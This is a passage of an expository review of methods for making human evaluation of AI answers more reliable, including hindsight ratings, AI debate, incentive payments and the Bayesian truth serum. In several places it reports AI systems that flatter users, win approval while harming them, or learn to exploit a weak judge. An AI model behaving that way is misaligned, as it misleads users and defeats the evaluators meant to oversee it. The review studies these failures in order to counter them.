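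*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) found that lay people miss some behaviors more than others in replies from a much newer model, GPT-5.6. The model replied to Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice, either with no special instruction or in the role of a close friend or therapist. Two clinically trained raters and 94 US adults from Prolific looked for the same behaviors in the replies. One group of behaviors, called endorsement, included agreeing with the user's explanation of events or moral judgment of other people.

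By majority vote, the lay raters detected 86% of the comforting behaviors that both trained raters had found, but only 60% of the endorsements (18 of 30, 95% confidence interval 42 to 75%). They rarely reported endorsement where both trained raters saw none. They also rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). Across the full set of replies, however, the friend agreed with the user's explanation of events more often, by 13 percentage points, and a developer who compared only helpfulness ratings would have missed this difference.

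Expert opinion is a less reliable standard here than in translation. The two trained raters' agreement was 0.80 on comfort but only 0.40 on endorsement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Endorsement can also be right, for instance when someone really has treated the user badly.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a similar gap between experts and crowd workers. In 48% of cases where experts considered a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw it as validating or understanding. But experts also disagree with each other for good reasons. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats their disagreement as worth studying because it can reflect different interpretations, which a single expert average hides.

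### Ratings after the consequences

Sometimes people can't judge advice properly until someone has acted on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots trained on ratings given before anyone acted on the advice with chatbots trained on ratings given afterwards.

The main setting was an online shop. A customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had three options. Only the chatbot could see their features. A language model played the customers during training. In one version, it compared two chatbots immediately after talking to them. In the other, it compared them after making a purchase and learning whether the product had the required feature.

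The researchers scored the true benefit to the customer as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a product with the feature, the score was the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid. In one simulation, training on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true benefit of −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings produced a satisfaction of 0.41 and a true benefit of 0.18.

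Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people through Prolific and assigned half to each kind of chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
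|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

None of these people had taken part in training, yet their first ratings of the two chatbots were practically the same. Once they knew the outcome, their ratings of the two chatbots differed by more than a point. Their first ratings correlated significantly with true benefit for one chatbot, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings.

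The main weakness is that a language model supplied the training ratings. In a separate check, the model's preferences matched those of the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested, which is reassuring for this task. The task was also unusually simple, with one clear requirement and an outcome that buyers learned almost immediately.

Even there, evaluators with hindsight could miss errors. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended a $950 model as the only suitable option and did not mention a suitable one for $770. Customers learn only about the product they buy, so this customer would have had no reason to complain.

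Liang and colleagues also calculate how much waiting longer can help. Suppose each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. If evaluators judge what they have seen correctly, their error about the difference between two chatbots after N steps is at most

γ^(N+1) × the largest possible difference

With γ = 0.9, the limit after 10 steps is 31% of the largest possible difference, and after 50 steps it is 0.5%. Few developers can wait that long before releasing a model.

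Real outcomes also depend on many things besides the advice. If good advice leads to a good result 60% of the time and bad advice 50% of the time, an evaluation needs nearly 400 outcomes for each kind of advice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some people never learn the outcome, such as the users in Sharma and colleagues' study who still held a false belief.

Simulating outcomes avoids the wait for real ones. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps, because the chatbot's claims do not influence the simulator's predictions. The true benefit was 0.12 when they simulated outcomes with the small chatbot's own underlying model, and 0.18 with a larger simulator. But if the simulator and the chatbot have both learned the same false medical claim, the simulation will make bad advice look successful. Actual outcomes don't have this problem. Their errors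 also have different causes from those in expert opinions, so actual outcomes and expert opinions could serve as the pair of anchors that Afrin and Shihab's method requires.

### Being fooled or liking agreement

Outcome information can also help explain why people rate agreeable answers highly. They may think these answers are correct, or they may like agreement even when they know it is wrong. In May 2026, Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran registered a trial (*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*) that could distinguish between these explanations.

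The plan was for 800 US adults to answer multiple-choice questions, some about English usage and math and others about social and political facts. On 30 questions, each person would see an AI answer, estimate the probability that it was correct, and rate it from 0 to 5 stars. Half of the participants would learn the right answer before rating and half afterwards.

The researchers control when the AI agrees. If a person answers correctly, the AI agrees 75% of the time. If the person is wrong, the AI's answer depends on the group:

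| AI's response to a person's wrong answer | High-agreement group | Low-agreement group |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the person | 45% | 25% |
| Gives the correct answer | 44% | 47% |
| Gives a different wrong answer | 11% | 28% |

The AI is therefore about equally accurate in both groups but agrees much more often in one. The researchers also vary the wording of its explanations independently of whether it is right or agrees.

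The key comparison is between wrong answers that agree with the rater and wrong answers that don't. In an invented example, raters who don't yet know the truth give the agreeing answers 4.0 stars and the others 2.5, a gap of 1.5. Raters who know the truth give them 2.4 and 2.0, a gap of 0.4. These raters can't be mistaken about whether the AI was right, so their gap would measure a liking for agreement, and the remaining 1.1 of the first group's gap would come from being fooled.

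People who learn the correct answer also learn whether their own answer was right. Those whose answer matched the AI's wrong answer discover their own mistake, while those whose answer differed may have been right, and this could affect their mood and their rating. The cleanest test would use only people who were wrong and compare how they rated AI answers that repeated their mistake with how they rated AI answers that made a different one, and the design produces both kinds of answer.

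Caprini and colleagues do not appear to have published results yet. Their registration mentions a pilot in which the smallest effect was 0.62 standard deviations, but does not give the direction of that effect. If people are mostly fooled into thinking a wrong answer is right, developers could reduce the error by showing evaluators the correct answer. If people like agreement for its own sake, showing them the answer will not be enough, and developers will have to decide whether such approval should count.

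### Help from an AI assistant

Often no expert is available and the outcome has not occurred yet. An AI assistant can then help evaluators by checking facts, criticizing an answer or presenting opposing arguments.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on questions about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one statement, which could be the wrong one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

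The gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but judging by the percentages, only about 92 people took part. With so few, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Many participants began with a false belief about the topic, so part of the gain may have come from debate making them less sure of that belief without showing them which statement was right. In another experiment, people read a debate and then answered a related question it had not covered. Their gain was smaller, from 50.6% to 58.4%, and not significant.

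*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate helped people more than a single adviser did, this time with claims about COVID-19. People with mainstream beliefs benefited more than those who were more likely to start out wrong.

A single adviser is risky because people tend to follow it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more with stronger advisers, and so became less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people a model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model was unsure. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was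 wrong.

What the assistant shows people also affects how accurately they judge claims. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of presenting an AI fact-checker's work on claims it was unsure about. The presentations that helped most when the fact-checker was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, so they did not improve overall accuracy. Showing people the search results and evidence worked better. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's judgment was correct and did not change significantly when it was wrong.

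*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking the legal requirements for rulings against defendants who had not responded to a lawsuit. Assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's errors, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI assessments of teaching videos caught only 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They often recognized an error without changing their own rating.

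An assistant can introduce a shared error of its own, because everyone who uses it is exposed to the same mistakes. In an invented example, evaluators without help accept 40% of wrong answers. With an assistant, they accept 10% of the wrong answers it flags and 70% of those it approves. If the assistant flags a share h of wrong answers, then

false positive rate = 0.1h + 0.7(1 − h)

The false positive rate is 28% at h = 0.7, clearly better than with no assistant, but 52% at h = 0.3, which is worse. The assistant helps only if it flags more than half of the wrong answers.

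The value of h depends on the model under test and can change during training. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, so an assistant may miss the mistakes it is supposed to catch. Developers can estimate h by giving the assistant the trained model's wrong answers to questions that already have an answer key. Errors planted by hand may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own.

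Assistance can also become part of training. Carro and colleagues describe one study in which training AI debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on math problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In another, training through debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. A developer who uses an assistant to help the training raters should give the held-out evaluators a different one, or none, because two groups with the same assistant are likely to miss whatever it misses.

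## Evaluators with different incentives

Experts, known outcomes and AI assistants can all give evaluators better information, but evaluators also need a reason to use it and to report what they find. A crowd worker on flat pay earns the same whether their verdict is right or wrong, and a chatbot user who clicks thumbs-up gains nothing by being accurate. They may rate carelessly, favor pleasant answers, or give the rating they expect others to give. Different incentives could change each of these behaviors.

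Paying evaluators helps when a closer look would reveal something or when they know something they aren't reporting, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has. A viewer with a thousand dollars at stake would have seen the same misleading picture of the robot hand as everyone else.

### An experiment that already paid for accuracy

Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct verdicts, but the evaluators still accepted far more wrong answers after the model's training than before. Bonuses of this size were not enough to prevent the increase, but the experiment had no comparison group on flat pay, so it can't show how much they helped.

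The pay for judging a program depended on the evaluator's stated confidence:

| Stated confidence in the verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Let p be the evaluator's chance of being right. Claiming certainty earns 1 + 8p dollars on average, and claiming 75% confidence earns 2 + 2p. Certainty pays better whenever p is above 1/6, and anyone who picks the likelier verdict has a p of at least 1/2, so an evaluator who cared only about money would always claim to be certain. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from answering "unsure", and they acknowledge that the resulting scheme did not reward honest confidence. The evaluators mostly reported 75% confidence when the trained model's wrong programs fooled them, so they did not take full advantage of the scheme.

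The scheme did reward accuracy, since someone who claimed certainty earned 80 cents more per program for every 10 points of extra accuracy. Carelessness is therefore an even less likely explanation for the programming result.

The reading bonus was smaller relative to the work. Suppose a three-minute look gives a 55% chance of a correct verdict and a full 15-minute reading gives 90%. At $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, the full reading raises expected pay from about $2.33 to $2.85. Few people would read for another 12 minutes to earn 52 cents more, even if the time limit had allowed it.

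### Payment for correct verdicts

A proper scoring rule is a payment under which people expect to earn most by stating the probability they actually believe. One such rule pays

$10 × [1 − (outcome − stated probability)²]

where the outcome is 1 if the AI's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An evaluator who believes that the answer has a 70% chance of being correct faces these choices:

| Stated probability | Pay if the answer is correct | Pay if it is wrong | Expected pay |
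|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 70% | $9.10 | $5.10 | $7.90 |
| 90% | $9.90 | $1.90 | $7.50 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $0 | $7.00 |

If p is the evaluator's belief and r the stated probability, the expected pay in dollars is

10 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²]

The last term is the cost of misreporting, which is zero only when r = p. An evaluator who enjoys a flattering answer but thinks it has a 30% chance of being correct would lose $1.60 on average by stating 70%. The term p(1 − p) shrinks as the evaluator becomes more certain, so checking the answer also raises expected pay. Someone who starts at 50% and checks until 95% sure that the answer is right, or that it is wrong, increases it from $7.50 to about $9.50.

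The rule therefore discourages carelessness and a bias towards pleasant answers, but an evaluator who has fallen for a persuasive wrong answer will honestly report a high probability. *Collective Revelation* also points out that somebody has to observe the true outcome before anyone can be paid. This limits the rule's practical use, because a developer who knew every answer would have little need for evaluators.

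The usual compromise is to hide a few questions with known answers among the rest and pay annotators according to how they answer those. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that annotators will save effort by answering at random if nobody monitors them, and analyzes how many of their answers a company has to inspect. Someone who flips a coin will pass two check questions a quarter of the time. With seven, a coin-flipper passes less than 1% of the time, but a careful annotator who is right on 90% of such questions gets all seven right only 48% of the time, so many careful annotators would miss a bonus that required a perfect score.

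*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports a trial of this design on ratings of AI answers. The researchers recruited 90 annotators through Prolific and offered a bonus for getting every check question right. Half saw real comparisons as their checks, and the other half saw "instructed" ones, which apparently told them what to answer. Performance on the real comparisons better distinguished good annotators from poor ones. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the trial does not measure how much the bonus improved their work.

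That design would do little about shared error. For check questions, the researchers used the two comparisons with a reward model's most confident predictions, which gave the preferred answer a probability above 0.9999. Annotators therefore earned the bonus for matching a model trained on other people's choices. Such one-sided comparisons are also unlikely to include a persuasive wrong answer, so an annotator who notices obvious faults but trusts a confident tone could earn the full bonus. To reward people for resisting persuasion, a developer needs check questions where the wrong answer is persuasive and the correct one is determined by a test, an expert or an outcome.

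### Payment for verified faults

An evaluator on a flat fee has little reason to keep looking once an answer seems acceptable. A developer can give evaluators a reason to keep looking by paying for each fault that a separate checker confirms. Suppose the payment is $10, an answer has a 40% chance of containing a serious fault, and a ten-minute search has a 50% chance of finding it. The search earns the evaluator $2 on average. If a better model makes serious faults in only 5% of its answers, the same search earns 25 cents, and a sensible evaluator will stop looking. To keep evaluators searching, the developer would have to raise the payment or plant faults in some of the answers.

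Payment for faults can create a bias against the model. Evaluators earn nothing by recognizing that a correct answer is correct, so they may report anything that a checker might accept. A fine for rejected reports discourages this. If a confirmed fault earns b and a rejected report costs f, reporting pays only when the chance of confirmation is above

f / (b + f)

With a $4 payment and a $1 fine, evaluators should report anything with at least a 20% chance of confirmation. Raising the fine to $4 raises the threshold to 50%. Even with a fine, longer answers contain more statements to object to, so a raw count of faults could favor a model that says very little. Fault counts are more useful for finding what ordinary evaluators missed than for replacing their ratings.

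Two fault-finders can also help a developer estimate how many faults remain. If they search independently, a common estimate of the total is

(faults the first finds × faults the second finds) / faults that both find

This estimate fails when neither searcher can find certain faults. In an invented example, a set of answers contains 50 ordinary faults and 50 persuasive ones. Each searcher has a 60% chance of finding each ordinary fault and no chance of finding a persuasive one. On average, each finds 30 faults and they have 18 in common, so the estimate is 30 × 30 / 18 = 50. It leaves out all the persuasive faults, and paying the searchers more would help only if extra effort could reveal them.

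Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers asked to look for errors were still biased towards confident answers. To test whether paying raters to find errors works better, a developer could randomly divide one rater pool, pay half the raters for correct verdicts and the other half for confirmed errors, and check both groups against an answer key. The test should count the correct answers each group rejects as well as the wrong ones it accepts.

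Paying evaluators to find faults might also reveal knowledge that their overall ratings leave out, such as the errors that experts in *EduPanel* recognized without changing their ratings.

### Judges with no stake in the advice

Someone who asks about a quarrel with a friend has an interest in hearing that they behaved well. A developer can keep this interest from affecting the rating by having an uninvolved person rate the reply. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this could help, because people seem to judge a stranger's conduct more strictly than their own.

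The difference between users' and onlookers' ratings of the same replies reflects both the users' wish to be in the right and facts that only they know. For example, if users score supportive replies 0.5 points higher than critical ones and onlookers score them 0.3 points lower, the gap of 0.8 includes both effects. Giving both groups the same written dilemma removes the difference in knowledge, but people may care less about an imagined quarrel than about their own.

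Onlookers have weaknesses too. They usually see only the user's account of a dispute, and they can't tell whether the reply left that user feeling understood. An evaluator with no wish to be pleased may also still fail to notice that the reply has taken the user's side, a common lapse among Chi and colleagues' lay raters.

The design is most useful when users supplied the training ratings, because onlookers then lack one of the motives that shaped the model. If onlookers also supplied the training ratings, a held-out panel of onlookers will again share their blind spots. Involvement also doesn't necessarily make people favor agreement, as Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment showed. Someone who will suffer the consequences of bad advice may examine it more carefully than an onlooker would.

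### Payment for agreement

A developer without an answer key can instead pay raters for agreeing with one another. This encourages effort, because random answers rarely match careful ones, but it also rewards shared errors. Suppose 70% of a rater pool accepts a persuasive wrong answer, and each rater earns $1 for matching another rater chosen at random. A rater who has found the flaw expects to earn 30 cents for rejecting the answer and 70 cents for accepting it, and so has a reason to conceal the flaw.

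Economists have developed more careful payment schemes, called "peer prediction", which score people by how their reports relate to those of their peers. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, mention aligning AI systems with human preferences as one use. They explain that the usual methods give honesty the highest expected score if other people are honest too. This is enough only if each extra point is worth the same to the rater, which isn't true of an all-or-nothing bonus. They propose a stronger guarantee, under which honesty also gives the best chance of reaching any particular score. No earlier method met this standard without strong assumptions.

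### The Bayesian truth serum

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a scoring method that removes the advantage of siding with the majority. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted, even if few people give it.

A person's score has two parts:

answer score = log(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

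prediction score = sum over all answers of actual share × log(person's predicted share / actual share)

The average in the first part is a geometric mean. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, so it rewards accurate predictions.

Respondents do best by answering honestly because their own opinions are a clue to how common those opinions are. Someone who prefers red wine will tend to give a higher estimate of red's popularity than someone who prefers white. The average prediction includes the white-wine drinkers' lower estimates, so the red-wine drinker should expect red to be more popular than predicted. This reasoning also applies to people with unusual opinions, but it assumes many respondents who start from the same background beliefs, draw sensible conclusions from their own opinions, and expect others to answer honestly.

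Researchers have tested the method on people who might claim knowledge they don't have. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, participants said whether they recognized brand names and scientific terms, a third of which were made up. Claims to recognize the made-up items scored very badly, and paying people according to their scores led to more truthful answers. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* also reports improved honesty in large online surveys.

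These results suggest that the method could counter evaluators' wish to conform or seem knowledgeable. An evaluator who privately doubts a popular answer would have a reason to report the doubt. But the payment rewards honest opinions, which can still be false.

### Picking the surprisingly popular answer

Developers could also choose between answers using people's predictions of how others will answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict.

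Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 65% of people say yes, but people predict on average that 75% will. "No" is then more popular than predicted (35% against 25%), so the rule picks "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. Under the truth serum's answer score, "no" would earn log(0.35/0.25) = +0.34 and "yes" would earn log(0.65/0.75) = −0.14, treating those predictions as the geometric means.

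The rule works because some people know more than others. If Philadelphia were the capital, even more people would say yes, perhaps 90% instead of 65%. People who don't know whether it is the capital will predict a share between those two figures, so the actual share of yes votes is below the average prediction. In the experiment, people who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority.

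Prelec and colleagues also prove that no rule using only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Their proof uses simplified models of the Philadelphia question and of a similar question about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
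| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two cases. This resembles the earlier result that ratings alone cannot separate true quality from shared error. However, using the predictions requires an assumption about how people form them.

### Accuracy in the original and later tests

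Across 490 questions, Prelec and colleagues found that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for questions about state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge questions, where people often predicted a nearly even split, which gave the rule little information to use. On the 290 questions with recorded confidence, the rule made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

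The test on art prices comes closest to correcting a shared bias. Professionals and members of the public knew that few artworks are expensive, so they guessed low. The average professional had a 30% chance of saying that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel said so only 10% of the time, because voting counted the same background knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

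Results for forecasts are less impressive. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared three ways of combining people's predictions. This table shows the percentage each got right:

| People and events | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 216 football games | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
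| Best-informed students, same games | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Crowd workers, 110 US election races | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Best-informed workers, same races | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Mostly basketball fans, 465 games | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

The rule performed best whenever the group did well on a knowledge test, but its margins were small. Among the best-informed students, it beat the majority by only two and a half games. Self-rated expertise was a poor substitute for a test. Among workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the rule got 71.8% of races right and the majority got 77.3%.

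A coding error made an earlier football study appear to favor the rule over a majority vote. Lee, Danileiko and Vi corrected it in *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"*, which lowered the rule's score from 174 to 170 correct games out of 256, slightly below a majority vote of the same people. A small surplus of votes can come from chance or wishful thinking as easily as from knowledge. In one game, participants expected 20% of the group to pick the Cleveland Browns and 22% did, so the rule chose the Browns, who lost.

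Other ways of using the predictions may work better. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) asked for probabilities instead of votes and used people's predictions of one another's forecasts to find those who knew more. On 500 yes-or-no problems, their method outperformed all the others they tested.

### Why the rule needs informed raters

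The rule depends on some people knowing the right answer and realizing that most others don't. Suppose a panel judges a program that looks good but doesn't work, and the developer asks each evaluator to predict what share of the panel will accept it. The numbers are invented:

| What the evaluators know | Panel accepts | Average predicted acceptance | Rule's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% find the flaw and predict 80% acceptance; the rest predict 95% | 80% | 92% | Reject (correct) |
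| 20% find the flaw but predict 10% acceptance; the rest predict 95% | 80% | 78% | Accept (wrong) |
| Nobody finds the flaw; 5% reject by accident; everyone predicts 90% | 95% | 90% | Accept (wrong) |

In the second case, the informed evaluators think the flaw is obvious, and their expectation that most people will find it is enough to reverse the verdict. In the third, the panel has no knowledge for the rule to recover. A developer could make informed evaluators more common by adding specialists to the panel or giving some members more time. It could also tell everyone roughly how many informed evaluators there are.

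People who want a particular model to win could also manipulate the rule by predicting few votes for it, which makes its actual vote count look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the truth serum's payments, because false predictions reduce a person's payment.

### Language models as the crowd

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas with language models in place of human respondents. They had five open models answer yes-or-no questions and predict how the votes would split. They combined the answers, 25 from each model, using the surprisingly popular rule, a majority vote and three kinds of weighted vote. None of these methods was consistently more accurate than a single answer.

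On a set of expert-level questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time, so choosing the surprisingly popular answer did far worse than guessing. On the other sets, the opposite answer was right about as often as a guess. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the failure to shared errors and the lack of an informed minority. The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at identifying the truth. Their choices were correlated even when they were asked to read a random string of characters and pick one of four letters, a task with no correct answer.

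Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy had more success using the truth serum as a training reward in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026). They gave a model a true-or-false question and the user's opinion, then sampled a group of answers, each with a prediction from 0 to 100 of how the group would split. The reward was the truth serum score, so training needed neither an answer key nor human ratings. After training, the model changed 4% of its answers under pressure from the user, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

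The reason for the improvement is unclear. It disappeared when Mytsyk and colleagues removed the prediction score, but a different method that asks for no predictions also reduced sycophancy. Both successful methods give larger rewards for rarer answers, and the researchers suspect that this caused the improvement, though they tested only four methods on one dataset. Their theory also concerns whether a model reports the answer its training supports, and that answer may be wrong.

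Neither experiment used human raters. A developer could test the surprisingly popular rule on a held-out human panel by asking each evaluator to predict how many others will accept an answer, then comparing the rule and the majority vote with an answer key. The test would be most informative on wrong answers that most of the panel accepts, because a majority vote gets those wrong.
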